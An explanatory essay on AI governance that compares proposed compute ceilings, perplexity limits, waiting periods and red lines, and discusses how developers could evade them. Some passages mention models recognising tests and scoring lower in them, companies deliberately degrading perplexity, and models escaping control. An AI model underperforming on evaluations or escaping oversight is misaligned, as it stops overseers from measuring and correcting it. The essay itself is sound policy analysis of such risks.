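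Two AI developers are rarely level, and any ceiling on compute will suit one better than the other. Suppose A has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, B's largest used 10^25, and both may keep using what they have built, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. A ceiling of 10^25 would leave A with a model that B could never legally match, while a ceiling of 10^26 would let B catch up. Both might prefer either ceiling to a race, but A would want the lower and B the higher. If A also had many more chips, it might instead want a ceiling so high that only it could reach it soon. The stakes would be vastly larger than a dollar, and choosing a round number would not settle the disagreement, because both ceilings are round.

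Schelling was more optimistic about unequal outcomes. He thought the disadvantaged side often accepts the conspicuous option because it knows the other side expects it to, and that a solution favoring one side may be the only one both sides can expect each other to accept. His evidence came from small, informal samples, and it was not strong in the heads-or-tails game, where the conflict was plainest.

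Talking may help more than he or the skyscraper experiment could show. In an experiment by Isoni and colleagues (2014), summarised by the American Economic Association, pairs of players exchanged messages while dividing up disks on a board, and got nothing if they were still claiming the same disk at the end. A disk's position did not affect its value, but placing some disks nearer to one player still seemed to tilt the result. So conspicuous features can affect a bargain even when people are free to discuss it. Rivals who talk can also trade, for instance by offering a concession on another matter to the side that is less keen on a ceiling. They could agree on an unequal line, but probably only after hard negotiation.

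### Testing 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

Four tests for a line follow from this. It should differ from nearby lines in a way that both sides notice. Each side should be able to see whether the other has crossed it. Accepting it should not disadvantage one side much more than the other. And few nearby lines should be equally good candidates.

"No nuclear weapons" does well on three of the tests. Using any nuclear weapon is a different kind of act from using none, an explosion is hard to hide, and no other rule about nuclear weapons stands out nearly as much. The line did less well on equality, since Dulles thought it deprived the United States of an advantage, but it still held. The tests therefore help predict how easily a line will catch on, though a line might fail one and survive.

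People disagree about whether AI has any line as natural as that, but compute increases continuously. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be practically the same as one trained with 10^25, which stands out only because of how people write numbers. A developer could go from 10^24 to 10^25 by running ten times as many chips for the same time, and to 10^26 by using ten times as many again, without changing the kind of work involved.

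A power of ten should resist small increases better than the numbers around it. If a developer asked to raise a ceiling from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25, the others could ask why it should not be 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer would have no good answer. Roundness does not protect against a proposal to multiply the limit by ten, because 10^26 is just as round and, written this way, differs from 10^25 by a single digit.

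Schelling's puzzle about money shows the same difficulty. Thirty-eight of his 41 respondents named a power of ten, but only 12 named the same one. A negotiation over compute might easily begin this way, with everyone agreeing that the limit should be a power of ten but not on which one.

Compute has advantages over abilities for observing a breach, but nobody can watch a run cross a compute line. A run that has just passed 10^25 looks the same from outside as it did an hour earlier. Inspectors have to estimate the total from the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. If that estimate could be 20 percent too low, a run they put at 9 × 10^24 might really have reached about 1.1 × 10^25. This uncertainty leaves room for honest disputes near the line, whichever power of ten it is set at.

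None of the three numbers can be given a fixed score for equality, because each would favour whichever developer was better placed when the line took effect. The same ceiling could suit A one year and B the next.

All three do badly on the last test, because each has the other two as rivals. Precedent might break the tie, and Schelling thought it influences bargains far more than logic warrants. European law uses 10^25, the American order of 2023 used 10^26, and the MIRI draft proposes 10^24. But both governments used their numbers to trigger reporting, which is a poor precedent for a ban, and negotiators would still have to choose between the two.

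People can also make an option stand out by proposing it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a finder and an owner had to agree in silence on a reward out of $16 of lost money. A respected mediator suggested $5 to both of them and left, and all fifteen respondents accepted his figure. In another, one player proposed R before communication was cut off, and the players then chose among five letters. Thirteen of 17 chose R, though the other player had not agreed to it. The samples were tiny and the stakes trivial next to those in AI. Still, rivals might converge on a limit that was initially no better than its neighbours because a body they both respected proposed it first and proposed no others.

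He also found that extra details could spoil the effect. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking to each other, most respondents divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally. Negotiators who weighed algorithms, data and chip quality as well as the count of operations might measure the danger they feared more accurately, but they would have more numbers to disagree about.

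## Which training-compute limits have been proposed, and why those numbers?

Legislators and treaty drafters have proposed training-compute limits of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. As far as anyone has explained them, none of these numbers comes from a calculation of where danger begins.

### Reporting triggers already in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, the Act's term for harm on a scale that could affect public safety or the whole European market. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, a lower line at 10^23 FLOP decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. Between the two lines, a developer has to document its model and respect copyright. Above 10^25, the developer also has to test the model, report incidents and secure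 the model against attack.

Legislators seem to have based the number on the size of the largest models that existed at the time. Digital Magazin reports that the European Commission puts models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in roughly this range, though their makers have published no exact figures. A line there would have covered only a handful of systems in 2023, but it now covers many more, including Meta's openly released Llama 3 405B, which Austria's regulator estimates at 3.8 × 10^25. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

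The American number is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations without giving a reason for the figure. That was more than the estimated training compute of any model then known, and Llama 3 405B would have fallen well short of it. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure.

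The order was revoked in January 2025, but two states kept its number. Later that year California adopted SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York adopted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, but neither law forbids training larger models. State legislators probably kept 10^26 because companies already knew it, as Schelling would have expected of a number with a precedent.

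### What MIRI's draft treaty would forbid

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not by itself stop developers from making old models stronger. After the main training run, developers usually do *post-training*, which teaches a model, for example, to follow instructions or reason through problems. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more than 10^24 FLOP. Because developers have released many of these for anyone to download, no government could take them back. The draft treaty therefore lets people keep using them but bans post-training that takes more than 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training.

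The drafters also had to define an operation, because computers can do arithmetic with longer or shorter numbers and work faster with shorter ones. Inspectors would convert a training run into the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, or count the operations the chips actually performed if that total was higher, so a developer could not make a run look smaller by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The treaty backs up its limits on training by limiting unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on one task, or are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen because individuals rarely own that many chips, and because it would be difficult to evade the limits by spreading a large training run over many smaller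 groups.

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 10^23 in 73 days, and 10^24 in two years. So the ban on large post-training runs looks much easier to break than the ban on large training runs. Someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could post-train an existing model past the limit in under three months without using a monitored facility.

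### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. That would mean setting the limit just below the true threshold, but nobody knows where that is, so the group had to reason from existing models.

MIRI did not consider the leading models of late 2025 dangerous, but thought they might be close to some worrying abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes about AI speeding up research inside those companies. MIRI therefore put the line below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, a small sum for a leading developer.

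A government could want a low line for a different reason, such as fear of mass unemployment. It might then want nobody to train anything more capable than today's models, since even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI, by contrast, hopes that some models better than today's would be safe, but it recommends staying below the frontier because it does not know how much better they could be and still be safe.

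MIRI set the line below the frontier partly to allow for delay. It imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after it wrote, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, which is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B. MIRI suspects that recent progress has been faster still. People have used models of that strength without losing control of them, so the argument for the line still holds, but the line is less cautious than it looks.

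MIRI chose the 10^22 line, where monitoring starts, for a more practical reason. It wanted the line high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. Reaching it takes sixteen expensive chips running for a week, which is more than most such users would ever attempt. Scher and colleagues add that models of this size have so far appeared harmless.

Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would check that developers training above 10^22 FLOP used only approved techniques. They would check nothing below that limit, so a group that had secretly found better algorithms could use them there undetected. MIRI is betting that such a group still could not reach superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP, much like its admitted gamble on 10^24. Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat their numbers "only as guesses".

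### Other treaties, with and without a number

Two years earlier, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed a ban on systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. This ban is stricter than MIRI's because states would have to prohibit possessing and using such systems as well as developing them, so governments would have had to take GPT-4 out of service. From 10^21 FLOP upwards, developers would have to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits.

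Both drafts put the ban at 10^24 operations, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, and MIRI converts to 16-bit ones. If one 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit operations, as in MIRI's formula for chip power, a run at Miotti's limit would be twice as large as MIRI allows. States that count differently could therefore accuse each other of cheating even if each had sincerely promised to stop at 10^24.

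The two drafts also give different people control over the number. Under Miotti's draft, the signatories would review it at least once a year in Geneva, and an international agency, once negotiated, could adjust it. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

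In a companion proposal, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) suggested that the United States and Britain begin with national caps. The first country to adopt the regime would then draft a treaty for the others.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found little agreement on the number. The proposed thresholds for starting to regulate training range from 10^21 (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (PauseAI, a campaign group). Trager and colleagues chose 10^24. A draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would also exempt a single multinational body from their ceiling of 10^24.

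Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that does not fix a number for its compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers above it would have to pass security and governance audits, and the institutes would test their models during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure the developer paused. These rules would apply to every laboratory, including any international one.

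This avoids committing anyone to a figure that might be wrong, but postpones the hardest part of the negotiation. The institutes could make one number stand out by jointly proposing it, as the mediator did in Schelling's puzzle about the lost money. But that mediator was a single person whom both sides respected. Scholefield and colleagues note that China has no official national institute, only five organisations that together do similar work, so it is unclear who would propose a number for China.

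*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), written by a PauseAI campaigner and seven others, proposes a different kind of enforcement. Its "Compute Pause Button" would make it physically difficult to exceed the limit. A small secure processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would count the chip's operations. Whenever the chip passed on a partial result, the processor would attach a receipt recording how much computing had gone into it. The receipts would be added up to get the total for the whole model, and the chips would stop when a run was about to exceed its limit.

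If this worked, rivals would depend less on noticing a breach in time to punish it. But Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the sealed processors to need several years of research. In the meantime, chip makers could update existing chips so that each stops after a set number of operations until its owner obtains a new licence. That might be possible within a year, but a well-funded cheat could probably tamper with the software or forge a licence. Developers might also evade limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into many small ones.

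Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an international body choose the limit and an expert panel revise it. They mention 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster as examples from regulatory proposals, without committing to a figure. A cluster of that speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

Two proposals from late 2026 would limit computing without capping the amount used in any training run. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue for ending production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories could still make chips that can only run approved models. A line between two kinds of chip should be easier to defend than a limit on quantity, although somebody would have to judge which chips are useless for training.

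In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. They think that a company under pressure to cheat could get around simple record-keeping, but that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Their limit also requires deciding what counts as capabilities research, which a limit on the number of operations does not.

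### Where the numbers come from

| Law or proposal | Number | What happens at the line | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to notify, test and report | Size of the largest models of 2023 |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 operations | Duty to report to the government | Round, with no reason given |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | Probably the 2023 order |
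| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training | Size of existing models, less a margin |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | Round, with no separate reason given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Inspection and approval | Reach of hobbyists, and harmless record of models this size |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Monitoring of the chips | What individuals own |
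| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use | Round, with no derivation |
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation | Round, with no derivation |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None yet | Audits and a possible pause | Left to safety institutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None yet | Chips stop | Left to an international body |

No number in the table is based on an estimate of the training compute at which people would lose control. MIRI comes closest, because it reasons from models that people have used without losing control, but that record can only suggest that a line is low enough, not that a higher one would be too high. Nobody has permanently lost control of any of the thirty or so models above 10^25 either, and a government that wanted a ceiling of 10^25 could cite them.

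The European legislators and MIRI both started from the size of existing models. The legislators wanted to pick out the few largest models, so they set their line at about the size of those models, while MIRI wants to prevent anyone from going further, so it set its line below them. This difference in purpose explains much of the gap between the two numbers, and the two sides need not disagree about how dangerous any particular model is. A government that turned its reporting trigger into a ban would therefore be using a number chosen for a different purpose.

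MIRI's reasons would support 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24, so the exact figure came from rounding. Trager and colleagues and Miotti had both used 10^24 in 2023, and MIRI chose the same figure in 2025. If the threefold estimate is right, a run of that size could achieve in 2025 what had taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so a limit that tracked ability should have fallen. The match may be a coincidence, or 10^24 may have started to stand out to people who draft such treaties, which would make it easier for negotiators to agree on but no safer as a limit.

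## What lines other than compute have been proposed for AI?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP limits the size of a training run, but two developers can produce very different models with runs of the same size. In November 2026, several people inside and outside the leading companies proposed other kinds of lines. Some would limit how capable a model may become, and others would slow the use of AI to build better AI.

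### A limit on how well a model predicts

On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

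The limits would rest on perplexity "and other measurements". A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. A tester finds the model's *log-perplexity* by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, dropping the minus sign, and averaging the results over a long text. A lower score means better prediction.

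Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's scores come from internal code that it kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The third column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this score.

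| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki connects with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The jump in mathematics seems to have strongly impressed him. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After the company moved to the model at 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

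Pachocki reached the window of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress. He expects further "transformative capabilities" there, but he does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He did not propose the window as the limit, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date. The forecast rests on only a few past models, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

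Negotiators looking for a memorable number in the window could pick 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. At that score, a model would be exactly as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. But the score has that meaning only for a particular text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens, and companies differ in both.

### Comparing scores between rivals

David Manheim objected the same day to comparing companies by their scores per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any fixed limit than they are.

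Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total score of 108. One splits the passage into 120 tokens and gets 108/120, or 0.90 per token, while the other splits it into 150 and gets 0.72. The second would appear almost inside Pachocki's window, and the first would appear no better than GPT-4.

This difficulty is simple to fix. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's average by its number of tokens to recover the total, then makes the totals comparable. If both totals are divided by 120, both models score 0.90. OpenAI employees told Manheim that such an adjustment would not be hard, and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. He replied that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave it to their rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. As with Schelling's mediator, whoever proposes a measure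 first can make it stand out, but here the proposer is also a competitor.

Differences in the test text would be harder to settle. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders cannot check scores on OpenAI's private code. A model trained on a lot of similar code would also do better on it than an equally capable model trained on other material. Microsoft's AI chief says the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Rivals could give a shared secret text to an independent tester, but they would first have to agree on its contents.

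Developers normally want a low perplexity score, but a limit would give a company that wanted to keep going a reason to make its model look worse than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

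### Progress that the score misses

Perplexity measures the base model, which the main training run produces. One weakness that Mint quotes from Pachocki's post is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. If companies agreed to stop at 0.70, they could keep improving models at that score through post-training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape in this way. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download, over time, among those whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. On those figures, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.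 Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each answer two yes-or-no questions. One puts 51 percent on the correct answer both times, so it gets both right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. The other puts 99 percent on the first correct answer but only 45 percent on the second, so it gets one right, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.40. This mismatch matters more in a dispute about whether one model has crossed a line than in a broad trend over many models.

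Pachocki raises the further difficulty that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If this floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of its avoidable error, and improving only from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remainder. Equal steps on the scale would then stand for larger gains in ability as scores approached the floor, as Pachocki expects. Parties who relaxed a limit by 0.05 each time might concede more than they realised.

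Even so, perplexity probably tracks ability better than compute does, because it falls when developers find more efficient methods as well as when they use more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reproduces a comment making this point from an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for use alongside other measures.

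### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman turned his idea into two principles. The first limits how far superintelligence may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. For the second, they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

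Altman and Brockman's proposal gives rivals a reason to look for a line but does not yet define one. They did not explain how a perplexity score would show how far a model is ahead of people. A model can be much better than any person at predicting the next token of a program and still be worse at planning a project. According to Diario TI, they also named no inspector or penalty. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

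### Making new models wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes limiting what a company may do with a model after building it. He worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He sees this as a spectrum that starts with chores such as writing code that filters data, which companies have used AI for for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement, the successor would do the same, and people would understand none of it. He thinks that last stage would be dangerous and might be close.

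To draw a line between the extremes, Amodei proposes that the law forbid companies to use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until they have waited 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. For now, Anthropic has promised only a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that safety, compliance and security work may continue during the wait, which Amodei likens to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

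The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the promise almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that Anthropic was six generations of models away from losing control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He compared Amodei to a driver heading through thick fog towards the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85.

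Progress would continue during a wait because the company could still use its older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If research runs at twice the unaided speed with the newest model and 1.5 times the unaided speed with its predecessor, a 14-day wait would delay research by 3.5 days, because researchers using the predecessor would still do work that would take 10.5 days with the newest model. Six such waits would delay research by three weeks, or by about four and a half months if each lasted 90 days.

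Häggström also thinks that Anthropic should wait longer on its own, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. Their dispute depends largely on whether he is right about safety. If careful work can make the next model controllable, even a wait of a few weeks has some value, provided that people use it for safety work. If it cannot, companies could complete every wait and still build a model that escapes their control, only slightly later.

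Two rivals could count to 14 or 90 in the same way but might disagree about when to start. A developer may keep adjusting a model for months, so the end of training is partly a matter of definition, and somebody has to decide whether the model "advances the frontier". Inspectors would also need to see what the company's staff were doing with the model, which nobody could judge from outside.

### A cap on the share of computing used for research

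Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as the international agreement that MIRI proposes.

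Under their scheme, a company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, the company uses 66 percent of its computing for capabilities before the limit. That share includes 2 percentage points of computing for customers, which count because the company trains on the results.

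The hard part is deciding which work counts. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that they cannot define this precisely. They argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from computing it has classed as something else.

Unlike a fixed limit, a percentage cap also allows more research as a company gets more chips. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, and if it bought another million, it could use 300,000. As long as a rival had half as many chips, it would be allowed half as much research. That would preserve the leader's advantage, so the leader might like the rule and the rival might dislike it. Fifteen percent does not stand out from 10 or 20, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in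 any detail.

The AI Futures Project has also raised the idea of limiting the risk a company may run in a month, which would come closest to what people want to control. A limit of one in a thousand a month, for example, would allow a risk of about 1.2 percent over a year. But no instrument measures the chance of losing control, so two honest companies could give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

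### Red lines, and Segerie's answer to Habryka

Other proposals would forbid particular abilities or uses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, asks governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its suggestions include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission.

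The deadline is now weeks away, and an agreement looks unlikely. Amodei's November essay mentions much more modest steps. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, but neither would ban any AI capability.

"No AI in charge of nuclear launches" is close to Schelling's "no gas", because it rules out a whole kind of act. A ban on systems that can improve themselves is much less clear, since Amodei's spectrum begins with chores everyone already allows. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that such red lines have no clear trigger. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the appeal, replied that people should then create an arbitrary one.

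Segerie's answer is good if the problem is disagreement. Rivals who cannot say exactly when a model becomes able to copy itself could agree to count it as able once it succeeds in five out of ten attempts on a given test. The cutoff would be arbitrary, but everyone would know when to stop.

The parties would have to agree on much more than the five successes. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time would still reach five successes in ten attempts about 37 percent of the time. If two laboratories each tested it once, they would disagree about whether it had crossed the line in nearly half of all cases. If the rule required 50 successes in 100 attempts, the same model would reach that mark only about 3 percent of the time, so the number of attempts matters as well as the success rate. The parties would also have to fix which tools the model may use and how hard the testers must try to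 draw out its abilities. If Pachocki is right that models will increasingly recognise tests, a model might do worse in a test than it would outside one.

Habryka's objection still applies when the question is safety. An arbitrary trigger settles when everyone must stop, but no one can tell from it whether the danger began at three successes or would not begin until ten.

### Four ways to compare the lines

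| Line | Can people check it before building the model? | Does it follow danger? | Can rivals compare readings? | Does one value stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute ceiling | Yes | Loosely | Yes, if they count operations in the same way | Several powers of ten |
| Perplexity limit | Partly, since developers can forecast the score and watch it during training | Better than compute, but it misses post-training | Not yet | Perhaps 0.69, but only on one company's scale |
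| Waiting period | Yes for its length, no for which models it covers | No, since it delays safe and dangerous models alike | Yes for the days, but only insiders can see how a company uses its model | 14, 60 and 90 days are all familiar |
| Cap on the share of compute | Yes, if the company plans and logs its use | Only by slowing progress | Yes, with shared rules for sorting jobs | No |
| Capability red line | No | Most closely | Only if they run the same test in the same way | Zero for banned uses, but nothing for abilities that grow by degrees |

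People disagree about which of these lines should count most. Amodei considered a legal limit on the computing that companies devote to capabilities, but according to UA.News he prefers to ban training and deploying models that reach a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards, with an agency setting the levels. Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps and ranks delays in deploying models second. He argues that a company stopped at a capability limit would keep discovering better methods, and that if a rival stole them, the restraint would probably end suddenly and the accumulated progress would come all at once.

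A cap on research computing would reduce that build-up, but it would not give anyone a reason to stop when a particular model looked dangerous. The cap could be combined with an ability test, so that the cap would slow progress and the test could determine when to halt. Dean and Larsen point out that audited records of computing would help with nearly every such scheme, since a company could otherwise obey a rule on some of its chips and break it on the rest.

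## Does a fixed compute number stay tied to danger?

A ceiling on compute protects people only if models trained below it stay less capable than the models they fear. Among models built at the same time with the same methods, more compute brings more capability. But developers keep improving their methods, so models trained below a ceiling fixed by treaty can become more capable over time.

### Same methods, different years

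In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that a developer using given methods cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model, but might be able to adjust a model to score lower on a benchmark without losing much real ability. They accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and capability, though they expected this to happen gradually.

Later evidence supports the link for models of the same period. Meta released eight text models in its Llama 3 family within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The newsletter writer tmychow used them in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* to work out how benchmark scores rise with compute when methods hardly change. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted.

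In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and that the 8-billion version of Llama 3 beats Falcon, which has 180 billion. The smaller model in each pair is also newer, and she credits cleaner training data and better training techniques. Her examples compare parameters rather than operations, however, and a small model can still take many operations to train if the developer uses a huge amount of text.

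The two sides therefore mostly make different comparisons. Heim and Koessler hold methods fixed, while Hooker compares models from different years. A regulator who regularly revises a reporting trigger can accept both arguments, but Hooker's comparison matters more for a fixed ceiling, which has to work across years.

She also doubts that anyone could choose a good number, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but argues that compute and cost may be the only usable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate risks well.

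Other experts were divided too. In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.28, close to neutral, for the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. Opinions varied more on that statement than on any other.

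Respondents mildly favoured using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, at 0.68, though those from private companies leaned slightly against it, at −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Respondents overall agreed much more strongly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, although a ceiling would use it in roughly that way. Most invitees belonged to an OECD expert network, and more than half of all invitees did not take part, so the averages may not represent the field. The survey also closed in October 2024, just as developers were starting to change how they trained their best models.

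### Capability that the count misses

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, and attributed this to post-training. Most developers had been using about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, the main training run, than for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to make good use of far more post-training compute, especially through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason through problems.

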